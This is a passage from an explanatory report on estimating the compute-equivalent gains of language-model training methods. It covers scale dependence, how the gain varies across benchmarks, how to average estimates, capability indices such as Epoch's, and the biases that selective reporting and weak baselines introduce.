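Near 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2020 rule happens to balance model size and data well, so switching away from it gains almost nothing. At larger scales, the rule gives models far too little data. Because the gain from switching falls and then rises as compute increases, no single slope describes it, and someone who tested only at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have dismissed one of the more valuable changes of the period.

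According to later work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Kaplan's team misjudged the exponents because their models were small, they left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and they used a warm-up phase of the same length in every run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the error did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

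The calculated gain applies only to developers who followed the 2020 rule. Gundlach and colleagues say it is unclear what rule many developers used.

### The total, and how far to trust it

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and combined the gains. Moving from LSTMs to transformers scaled by the 2020 rule contributes a factor of 352, and switching to Chinchilla's rule contributes another 3.7. Everything else they counted contributes about 2.6, after a discount for overlap between components. The latest revision gives a total of 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. Commentary on the first version, including Epoch AI's newsletter post, gives totals above 20,000. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same changes might contribute a factor of only 20.

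The main objection is to how far the paper extrapolates. Epoch AI points out that the paper's experiments stop about five orders of magnitude below the compute level at which it reports its gains. The relationship between gain and scale might change over that range.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the result is to the slopes by making the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's slopes 25% larger or smaller. When they rotated the LSTM's curve around its measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total progress ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the slope and kept the coefficient a fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second test is less informative because it also moves the curve away from the losses they measured. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress.

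A 25% change in the gap is several times larger than the statistical error of the fit, which is at most 0.001 on each slope. The main doubt is whether the LSTM was well tuned, since better settings could make its curve steeper, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs. They did test some settings, finding that one layer worked better than two and that removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Their transformer slope agrees with another group's results, but they had no similar check for the LSTM.

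The direction of the effect is much better supported than its size. The gap widens within the range of the experiments, and the paper cites earlier work on speech models that also found a steeper curve for transformers, but the figure of 3,360 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Progress relative to what?

If a method's CEG grows with compute, a developer can appear to make steady progress by building larger models with the same method. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with an imaginary field that switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the amount of compute. Suppose the transformer's advantage over LSTMs is ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's. Measured against LSTMs, methods would seem to have improved tenfold in seven years, or almost 40% a year, although nobody improved them after 2018.

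Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models. These contain many sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. For a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more compute each year, the CEG grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against dense transformers.

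The zero depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models have a constant twofold advantage, which Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and found that the advantage grows with compute, exceeding sevenfold at 10²² FLOP for a well-chosen design. To check the prediction, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. It used about a seventh of the compute of a dense 6.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same trillion tokens, and slightly outperformed it.

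Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, uses this result to argue that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated how much progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues respond in their latest revision that newer ways of scaling the number of experts fall outside the period they studied. The advantage of Tian and colleagues' best design grows by roughly a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, according to their formula. If compute grows about fourfold a year, the advantage over dense transformers grows by around 15% a year. The choice of reference method would still matter a great deal, but that growth would no longer be zero.

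Scale dependence also means that effective compute is not proportional to training compute. Under the fitted curves for LSTMs and modern transformers, doubling a transformer's compute multiplies its LSTM-equivalent compute by about 2.6, whereas a constant CEG would only double it.

The dependence on model size matters for forecasts of AI systems that improve their own methods. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start from the common assumption that better methods and more compute affect capabilities only through their product. Under that assumption, scaling studies that measure the effect of extra compute also give the effect of better methods. They warn that this no longer holds if methods help large models more than small ones, and they ask AI companies for efficiency estimates at several scales.

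Forethought concludes that if most past gains needed growing compute, progress at a fixed amount of compute was slower than the usual estimates imply, so a cap on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer. But it notes that past gains may be a poor guide to the methods that become available at much larger scales.

### Which way a small-scale test errs

The error from applying a small-scale CEG to a large model depends on the kind of method.

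| Method | How the CEG changes as compute grows | Small-scale estimate for a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | rises | too low |
| Mixture of experts instead of a dense model | constant or rising | about right or too low |
| Chinchilla's rule instead of the 2020 rule | falls to about 1 near 10¹⁹ FLOP, then rises | far too low if tested near 10¹⁹ |
| Newer components within a transformer | nearly constant | about right |
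| Newer optimizers | disputed | too high or about right |
| Filtering the training data | may fall below 1 | too high |
| Removing the image encoder | may rise from below 1 to above 1 | may wrongly show a loss |

The evidence on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, is the hardest to interpret. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten alternatives with a carefully tuned AdamW, the standard optimizer. The best were about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion.

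Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tested several of the same optimizers and found a steady gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for model size. With the wrong adjustment, the gain quickly disappeared as models grew. They explain that tuning matters so much because loss falls very slowly with compute, so a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute.

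An apparent decline with scale can therefore be a tuning error. Wen and colleagues searched thoroughly for the best settings only up to about 0.5 billion parameters and extrapolated them to 1.2 billion, where they found the smallest gain. Their result may still be right, because they measured the 1.1 on models trained with eight times the compute-optimal amount of data, while Qiu and colleagues studied compute-optimal training. The best optimizer also changed with the amount of data per parameter, so a CEG can depend on that ratio as well as on total compute.

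Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, show even more clearly how much settings matter. One setting in their new optimizer controls how strongly past adjustments influence the next one. As models grew toward 2.6 billion parameters, the optimizer's advantage over AdamW shrank with this setting at 0.75 but grew with it at 0.85. Testing only small models could easily have led them to choose the wrong value.

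Forethought cites a paper in which filtering out low-quality text helped when compute was small, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. The 12-fold gain from better data that Patel and Han measured on small models may therefore not hold for larger ones, although better data involves more than filtering.

A small test can also lead developers to reject a method that would help at scale. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) studies models that handle images and text without the usual separate component for processing images. Its extrapolated curves for the two designs cross at around 10²² FLOP, beyond the range of the experiments. If the extrapolation is right, the simpler design would look worse in tests below that scale but be the better choice for a very large model. The crossing point moves to higher compute when developers train models on more data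 than is compute-optimal.

No one has published a curve of this kind for reasoning training. Forethought expects the gain from reasoning training to grow with scale, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. If so, a test on a small model would underestimate the gain, but Forethought calls the evidence suggestive at best.

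## Why the gain differs between benchmarks, and how to average it

A method's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) can vary widely between benchmarks, even when the model size and reference method are the same. To quote a single figure, researchers have to choose which benchmarks to include and how to combine the results. Either choice can change the figure by a factor of ten.

### The spread within a single method

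Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) ranges from about 1 on translation to above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates. On general question answering, Davidson and colleagues could show only that Toolformer beat a plain model trained with about 7 times as much compute.

The gain from RETRO, a retrieval method, varies even more. As a model predicts the next token, RETRO searches a database for passages similar to the text so far and passes them to the model. Its developers added it to already trained models with extra training that took less than 3.3% of the original compute. The models with and without retrieval had all trained on 420 billion tokens, so the ratio of any two models' sizes is also the ratio of their training compute.

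| Test | Score | Result | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | prediction error | 172 million parameters with retrieval beat 1.5 billion without | 8 |
| C4 (web text) | prediction error | 425 million with retrieval beat 7.5 billion without | 17 |
| Wikitext103 (Wikipedia articles) | prediction error | 172 million with retrieval beat 7.5 billion without | 43 |
| Curation Corpus | prediction error | almost no improvement | about 1 |
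| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | accuracy | almost no improvement | about 1 |

On Wikitext103, the smallest model with retrieval beat the largest plain model, so 43 is the highest ratio the experiment could have produced, and the true gain may be larger. The two C4 figures are also lower bounds, so they don't establish that retrieval helps larger models more.

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples in the prompt. Its CEG is about 2 on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, and above 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. In both comparisons, the baseline model's prompt had no examples. The CEG was also about 2 on a third test, PhysicalQA, but the baseline there was stronger because its prompt already contained one example.

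The CEG can also differ between two tests of the same subject. For PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers, a straight-line fit gave a CEG of 1,700 on MATH, a set of hard competition problems, and 5 on GSM8K. Such fits can give implausible values, but the matched pairs also gave a higher CEG on MATH (above 67) than on GSM8K (below 9). The contrast looks more extreme than it is because a CEG is an exponential. A CEG of 1,700 is 3.2 tenfold increases in compute and a CEG of 5 is 0.7, so on a logarithmic scale the gain on MATH is less than five times the gain on GSM8K.

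### What makes the tests disagree

The most obvious reason gains differ is that a method may supply something only some tests need. A calculator helps with arithmetic but not with a question about geography. Retrieval should help when the database contains text close to the passage the model is predicting, which is likely for an encyclopedia article. It should help less on LAMBADA, where the missing word usually depends on the passage itself. This would explain RETRO's results, though scoring differences may also contribute, since LAMBADA is the only one of the four tests that counts correct answers. Toolformer's translation result shows that a method's description can be a poor guide to its gains, because the model had a translation system and still didn't improve significantly.

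The baseline curve can also be steeper on one test than on another, partly because of the mix of questions. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a blog post on test design, points out that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to capability, but only within a narrow range. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes the group's index of model capability, compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult in that a model scoring 50% on one should score 50% on the other. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

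If gaining 13 index points takes ten times the compute, and the index rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, then a method that lifts a model from 20% to 80% on both tests has a CEG of 10 on ARC-AGI and over 400 on WeirdML. A method that worked exactly like extra training compute would add fewer points on WeirdML, the flatter test, and the two CEGs would agree. Differences in steepness make CEGs disagree only because most methods don't improve scores in the same proportions as more training does.

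The CEG also depends on how the benchmark is scored. Davidson and colleagues describe a method in which a model writes programming puzzles and solutions, a computer checks the solutions, and developers fine-tune the model on the correct ones. The smallest model improved more from this than from a 22-fold increase in compute, so the CEG is above 22. This estimate counts a problem as solved if any of a model's 100 attempts works. With 10 attempts, the CEG is significantly higher.

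Suppose a plain model solves half the problems on a test in 20% of attempts and never solves the other half. If fine-tuning raises the 20% to 60%, the score with one attempt triples from 10% to 30%. With 100 attempts, the score is 50% before and after, because even the plain model almost certainly succeeds at least once on every problem it can solve. The CEG would therefore be 1 when measured with 100 attempts, but could be large when measured with one. A user who needs a working answer the first time should care about the one-attempt score, while someone who can check a hundred programs automatically may prefer the 100-attempt score.

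Changing only the units of a score has no such effect. Converting percentages to log-odds, for example, leaves the models in the same order, so the same larger plain model still matches the improved one. Changing the number of attempts, however, can change which model scores higher.

### Reasoning models

Epoch AI's August 2025 study of reasoning training, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, covers GPQA Diamond, high-school competition problems from MATH, and Mock AIME, a practice version of a harder competition. Ho and Berg used GPT-4o as the baseline for both o1 and o3, although they thought o3 might have been built on GPT-4.1. The CEGs for Anthropic's Claude ranged from 1 to 100 and centered on about 10, and those for o1 and o3 were broadly similar.

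With up to 64,000 reasoning tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a CEG four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while Claude gained more on MATH. It would therefore be unsafe to predict a new model's CEG on GPQA Diamond by dividing its Mock AIME figure by four.

Ho and Berg also compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark for which Epoch AI had both. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement (a CEG of about 1), while most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. The benchmarks with little or no gain included GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction.

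One possible explanation is that a computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem, which gives developers a clear training signal, whereas a short story is harder to grade. Developers had also put more work into mathematics. But reasoning models did notably better on a visual physics test, and several outscored GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers, even though GPT-4.5 was known for its writing and had probably used more training compute. Ho and Berg conclude that it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a given benchmark.

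Estimates of the gain are subject to biases in both directions. Benchmarks consist largely of closed questions with easily checked answers, where reasoning models improve most, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the gain in everyday use. However, other progress in training methods may have made the fitted curve too steep and the CEG too low. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. A curve that is too steep distorts the figure for each test, whereas the choice of tests affects only how well the average represents other tasks. Part of the measured gain also comes from longer answers rather than from the training itself.

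### Choosing an average

Suppose a method has CEGs of 1, 4 and 64 on three tests. Several averages are possible, and they answer different questions.

| Summary | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 23 | If a developer trained a separate plain model to match the method on each test, how much compute would each take on average? |
| Geometric mean | about 6.3 | How large is the gain on average when every doubling of compute counts equally? |
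| Median | 4 | What is the gain on the middle test? |
| Maximum | 64 | How much compute would one plain model need to match the method on every test? |

The arithmetic mean is rarely what people want. One test's CEG of 64 makes up most of the total of 69, so the other two tests barely affect the mean. The mean also depends on which way the ratio is taken. Models using the method match the plain models with all, a quarter and a sixty-fourth of their compute on the three tests. Those shares average 42%, which is a saving of about 2.4 times, compared with 23 times from averaging the CEGs.

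The geometric mean avoids that problem. The three CEGs correspond to 0, 2 and 6 doublings of compute, which average about 2.7 doublings, or a factor of 6.3. Averaging the savings in the same way gives the reciprocal, 1/6.3. This makes the geometric mean the best default for estimating effective compute, which is itself a product. It still needs a figure for every test, and a single implausible estimate such as 1,200,000 can distort it.

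The median is more practical when some of the figures are only bounds. If the highest CEG is "above 64", the median is still 4, while the geometric mean becomes "above 6.3". If the improved model can do a task that no plain model can do at any size, that task can also go at the top of the ranking without a number. But the median doesn't reflect how large the other gains are, so it would still be 4 if the CEG on the best test were 4 instead of 64.

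Averaging the raw scores before converting them gives yet another result. Suppose plain models gain 20, 10 and 2 points on the three tests for each tenfold increase in compute. CEGs of 1, 4 and 64 then correspond to gains of 0, 6 and 3.6 points. The average gain is 3.2 points and the average slope is 10.7 points, so the CEG is 10^(3.2/10.7), or about 2. This means a plain model would need about twice the compute to match the method's average score. The result is well below 6.3 because the test with the largest CEG has the flattest curve, so its CEG of 64 raises the average score by only 1.2 points.

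None of these formulas corrects for a lopsided set of tests. Suppose the test with a CEG of 64 is a mathematics test, and the researchers add two more mathematics tests with the same result. The geometric mean rises from 6.3 to 16 and the median from 4 to 64, although the new tests provide no information about other subjects. Averaging within each subject first, then across subjects, brings the geometric mean back to 6.3. The weight given to each subject should also suit the purpose. A software company might give most of the weight to programming, but a forecaster interested in AI's general usefulness should not.

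### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Researchers can combine the test scores into one measure of capability and convert that into a compute equivalent, instead of averaging CEGs. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The ECI uses the S-shaped formula from Ho and colleagues, with one capability number for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark.

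Few models have taken all the tests, so the method relies on overlap. If one group of models took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B connect the two groups. The fitting procedure estimates the capability of each model, and the difficulty and slope of each test, that best fit all the scores. This allows an old model to be compared with a new one even if they have no test in common. The procedure uses no information about training compute or release dates.

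The current version of the index gives a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where tests are most informative. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Equal differences represent equal steps in capability, but a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

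Converting a difference in capability into compute requires a scaling curve for the index itself. Ho and colleagues assume that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where a better training method raises b. The CEG of an improvement is then e^(gain/k). They estimated k from three families of Llama models, whose developer, Meta, used one training recipe within each family. On their original scale, which differs from the 130-to-150 one, k was 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, an average of about 0.168.

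In their table, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1, at its high setting, scores 2.28. This gain of 0.51 is equivalent to about 21 times the training compute with the average k, and 13 to 70 times with the values for individual families. The gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a long reasoning budget is 0.25, or about 4 times the compute, with a range of 3.5 to 8. Combining the tests therefore doesn't remove the uncertainty in step 3 of the calculation, because the result still depends on a slope, which here comes from another company's models.

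The formula assumes that one number can fully describe a model's capability. If that were true, raising capability by a given amount would always be worth the same increase in compute, so a method would have the same CEG on every test, apart from measurement error. The CEGs of RETRO and Toolformer clearly differ between tests by more than that. If a method improves only one kind of task, the fit raises the model's estimated capability a little and leaves large errors on individual tests. Checking those errors is a simple way to detect a narrow gain that the index obscures.

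For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explains about 71% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues show two benchmarks that it predicts less well. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench. Google's Gemini models tend to show the reverse.

The index also has the same weighting problem as an ordinary average. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would double the weight of its content in the fit. The index's tests are diverse but probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning.

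### What one number hides

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the general index, 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also gives separate scores by subject. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. A company choosing a model to write code would therefore find Astra 3 points behind, even though it leads by 2 on the general index.

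Epoch AI calculates these subject scores by keeping each test's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimating each model's capability from the tests in one subject. Astra's 170 therefore means that it does as well on mathematics tests as the index predicts for a model with a general score of 170. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using the scores to compare long-term progress between subjects, because the calculation scales all of them to rise at the same pace as the general index. For the same reason, a point in mathematics and a point in software may not correspond to the same amount of training compute. A CEG for each subject would need its own scaling curve.

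Such differences can last for years. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have scored higher on software than on the general index. Their deficit in mathematics had shrunk to within a point by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Even a score for a single subject can combine very different changes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, combines three tests into an index for coding agents. GPT-6 Astra scored 62 on the index, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55. Astra scored 19 points higher than Sol on Terminal-Bench and 8 points higher on a test of questions about software, but 4 points lower on DeepSWE. If plain models improve with compute on all three tests, the upgrade from Sol to Astra would have a CEG well above 1 on Terminal-Bench and below 1 on DeepSWE.

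### How many abilities do benchmarks measure?

If benchmark scores had only one dimension, a few tests would be enough to measure any method. Epoch AI's data seem to support a single dimension. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests put models in exactly the same order. The correlation was 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

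Researchers also look for factors, hidden variables that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. The number of factors they report varies widely. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) examines 5,055 models' answers to 858 individual questions and interprets three factors as quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning.

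Some of this disagreement comes from how the studies count factors. The study that found one factor kept only factors larger than random data would produce. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to explain 85% of the variation, which tends to let in smaller ones, and they say that eight is not the only correct number. The choice of tests also matters, because a set of mostly mathematics and science questions can't reveal a separate ability to summarize documents.

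The range of models also has a large effect on the correlations. Models released years apart differ on almost every test, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that including them raises the correlations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to reduce this problem by analyzing models from different periods separately on four benchmarks. The largest component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. This fits the idea that reasoning training improves some abilities much more than others. However, the earlier group contains eight models and the later group only four, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor.

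These studies describe how finished models differ, not what a single method does. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two explanations for a strong common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving that ability improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Finished models would have much the same benchmark scores in both worlds.

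The difference matters for a CEG because a gain measured on a few tests would apply to the rest in the deep world, but in the contingent world it could be specific to the ability that the developers worked on, even though the tests are highly correlated across models. The post finds some evidence for the contingent world in a weak second dimension, on which the highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude. These models are good at using a computer to carry out tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches Anthropic's apparent priorities. The spread within single methods, such as RETRO's, is more direct evidence for the contingent world. A high correlation between two benchmarks is therefore not a good reason to test a method on only one of them.

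### When the tests miss a gain

A narrow set of tests can hide an improvement as well as exaggerate it. People usually worry about exaggeration, especially if the method's developers chose the tests. Improvements are most often hidden when the model already scores close to the maximum without the method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A method that made this model much better could add at most 2 points on the FrontierMath tier and nothing on ExploitBench.

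On a benchmark that follows the S-shaped formula, the same improvement that raises one model's score from 20% to 80% would raise another's from 98% to about 99.9%. On a 50-question test, that is at most one more correct answer, and a single mistake in the answer key would hide it. The CEG is then unknown, but someone who sees two nearly identical scores might easily record it as 1. If the 1 in the earlier set of 1, 4 and 64 came from such a saturated test, removing it would raise the geometric mean from 6.3 to 16.

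Replacing old tests with very hard new ones can cause the opposite problem, because a method may bring a model much closer to solving a task without producing any correct answers. A test with a wide range of difficulty covers more models, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that it has fewer questions at each level, so its results are noisier unless the test is also longer.

Some abilities are hardly tested at all. The general Epoch index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to calculate a separate cybersecurity score. A method that only made a model much better at finding security flaws would barely change its general score, so anyone using that score to set a safety margin would conclude that the method hardly mattered.

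Benchmarks that record only whether a task succeeded also don't measure improvements in how efficiently a model works. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra took an average of 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. A method that halved the number of turns without changing the final score would have a CEG of 1.

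## Selective reporting and weak baselines in published results

A method's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) varies so much between tests and baselines that whoever chooses them can strongly influence the result. Developers choose which tests to report, how carefully to tune the baseline, and whether to compare their method with a larger plain model, a comparison analysts often need to calculate a CEG. An analyst may then keep the highest of several results. Even if everyone is honest, these choices tend to raise the published figure.

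### Tests, comparisons and baselines

The choice of test can determine whether a change to a model looks like an improvement. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) retested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer, including transparent attention, which adds connections between layers. On English-to-German translation, the model with transparent attention scored 26.8, slightly above the plain transformer's 26.6. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it scored 54, compared with 72 for the plain transformer. Developers who tested only translation would have reported a small improvement.

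Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers are more likely to compare their method with a larger model when the comparison makes the method look good. Suppose half of all methods have a CEG of 6 and the other half 1.5, so the geometric mean is 3. If developers publish such a comparison for 80% of the strong methods but only 20% of the weak ones, the geometric mean of the published CEGs is about 4.5, even if each is accurate.

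The spacing of model sizes has a similar effect. If the next larger plain model used nine times the compute, a method with a CEG of 3 will normally lose to it, so the pair gives no lower bound. The analyst then needs a fitted curve or a near-tie to get any figure. Averaging many estimates reduces random errors but can't remove a bias that pushes most of them in the same direction.

A weak baseline raises the CEG even if the tests are fair. Poor settings waste compute, so a badly tuned model needs more of it to reach a given score. If the waste is the same at every scale, then:

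measured CEG = true CEG × (baseline's waste factor / new method's waste factor)

A waste factor of 1 means perfect tuning. If the baseline has a waste factor of 2, meaning it needs twice the compute it would with perfect tuning, and the new method has a waste factor of 1, the measured compute-equivalent gain (CEG) will be 2 even if the new method is no better than the baseline.

A baseline can also be weak because it leaves out a simpler version of the same method. The 2023 survey gives a CEG above 22 for fine-tuning a model on programming solutions that a computer has checked, but the baseline had no fine-tuning for programming. Davidson and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which a small model solved 7.5% of problems without fine-tuning, 21.5% after fine-tuning on unchecked solutions and 38.2% after fine-tuning on checked ones. Almost half of the total improvement therefore didn't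 depend on checking the solutions.

### Keeping the highest estimate

Suppose a method's true CEG is 2 on each of ten tests, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log₁₀ scale. A typical estimate is then off by a factor of about 2. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so:

log₁₀(highest CEG) ≈ log₁₀(2) + 1.54 × 0.3 ≈ 0.76

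The highest of the ten estimates will therefore typically be about 5.8, nearly three times the true CEG of 2. The table shows the typical highest estimate for other cases with the same true CEG.

| Number of estimates | Typical error: factor of 1.3 | Typical error: factor of 2 | Typical error: factor of 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
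| 10 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 12 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 17 |

The bias is smaller if the estimates share some of their error, for example because they all rely on the same guess about a model's training compute. If half of the variance is shared, the highest of the ten estimates falls from 5.8 to about 4.2. The shared error could still push all ten estimates up or down. If the method does help more on some tests, part of the highest estimate's lead is real, but that estimate still describes only the most favorable test.

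Davidson and colleagues keep the highest lower bound within each benchmark, which is reasonable only if the smaller model's win isn't due to chance. Suppose plain models gain 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute, and a method with a true compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 2 adds 3 points. A plain model with four times the compute should beat the improved model by 3 points. If chance moves the difference between their scores by about 5 points, the improved model will win about 27% of the time, and the analyst will record a CEG "above 4".

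Their procedure also has safeguards. When a paper had several plain baselines, they used the best one, which lowers the CEG, and they excluded pairs in which other enhancements contributed to the gain. They also left out some tasks they considered unrepresentative, a judgment that could bias the result either way.

Readers can add further selection by quoting only a method's result on its best benchmark. The survey's summary table lists a CEG above 43 for the retrieval method RETRO, with a note that the CEG was lower on other datasets. The geometric mean of RETRO's CEGs on the four tests described earlier is about 5, although two of the four values are lower bounds.

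### Retests of model designs

Independent retests remove some of these biases, because the researchers have less reason to favor a method and usually test many methods in the same way. Narang and colleagues at Google compared variants of a transformer with 223 million parameters on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation. They trained every variant for the same number of steps and, with a few exceptions, kept either the parameter count or the amount of computation roughly constant.

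Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that did were mostly small, added parameters or computation, or were invented in the same software that the team used for the retest. To check for programming mistakes, the team contacted the developers of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the team's version was correct.

The published losses allow a rough conversion to CEGs. The plain transformer's loss was 2.182 after an eighth of the training and 1.838 at the end. GeGLU, a different formula for part of each layer, ended at 1.792. If loss falls linearly with the logarithm of compute, GeGLU's CEG is 8^(0.046/0.344), or about 1.3. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design, ended at 1.758, for a CEG of about 1.6. Both figures may be too low, because loss falls more slowly toward the end of training. But they could also be too high, because the calculation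 only considers using the extra compute to train the plain transformer on more text, and a larger model might have made better use of it.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer methods and larger models. The team trained a plain model with 1.2 billion parameters and 19 modified versions on the same 23 billion tokens, then scored each by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Scores from three runs of the plain model, with different random starting points and data order, had a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

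Zhao and colleagues compared 19 modified versions with the plain model. Six seemed better, six seemed worse, and they could not distinguish the other seven from it. But with 19 comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 62%. After a strict correction for this, only two improvements remained: Softpick, which changes how the model decides which earlier tokens to attend to, and HybridNorm, which changes how the network rescales its internal signals. At 3 billion parameters, all three attempts to train a model with HybridNorm failed.

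Softpick's average over three runs was 0.9 points above the plain model's. The plain model gained 1.6 points when it grew from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters, which took about 2.5 times the compute. Softpick's CEG is therefore 2.5^(0.9/1.6), or about 1.7. That is probably too high, because the 3-billion-parameter model had only about 8 training tokens per parameter, compared with 19 for the smaller one, which makes the baseline curve too flat. If none of the 19 changes had any effect, the best would have beaten the plain model by about 0.4 points through luck, for a CEG of about 1.2.

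The results from the larger models are more encouraging than the study's title suggests. Zhao and colleagues retrained seven promising versions at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the plain model by 0.9 to 1.7 points, including two that had shown no clear benefit at the smaller size. These were new runs, so luck in the first round can't explain the gains. All seven comparisons rely on a single run of the plain model, but that run would have to be unusually poor to explain gains this large. The strict correction probably rejected some changes that help a little.

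The two studies also show that a better baseline can reduce a method's CEG. GeGLU had a CEG of about 1.3 in 2021 but made almost no difference in 2026, because the newer baseline already used SwiGLU, a very similar formula.

The 2026 retest also shows how strongly the result can depend on the metric. Sigmoid attention, which replaces the standard formula for weighting earlier tokens, had a validation loss 2.4% worse than the plain model's. That loss would suggest it is only moderately less efficient, but its average accuracy was 16 points below the plain model's and far below that of any other model in the study.

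### Retests of faster training methods

The learning rate can distort comparisons between methods that are supposed to reach the same performance with less training. Developers usually reduce this rate toward the end of training, and models tend to perform best only after that reduction. If researchers plan the same number of steps for two methods but compare them when the faster one finishes, they judge the slower one before its learning rate has come down.

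Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) found this problem in several of the papers they examined for *No Train No Gain*. They retested six methods on BERT and T5, two older types of language model, with training budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours on a reference computer. They tuned every method and set each learning-rate schedule to end when the budget ran out. Most of the gains disappeared by 24 hours.

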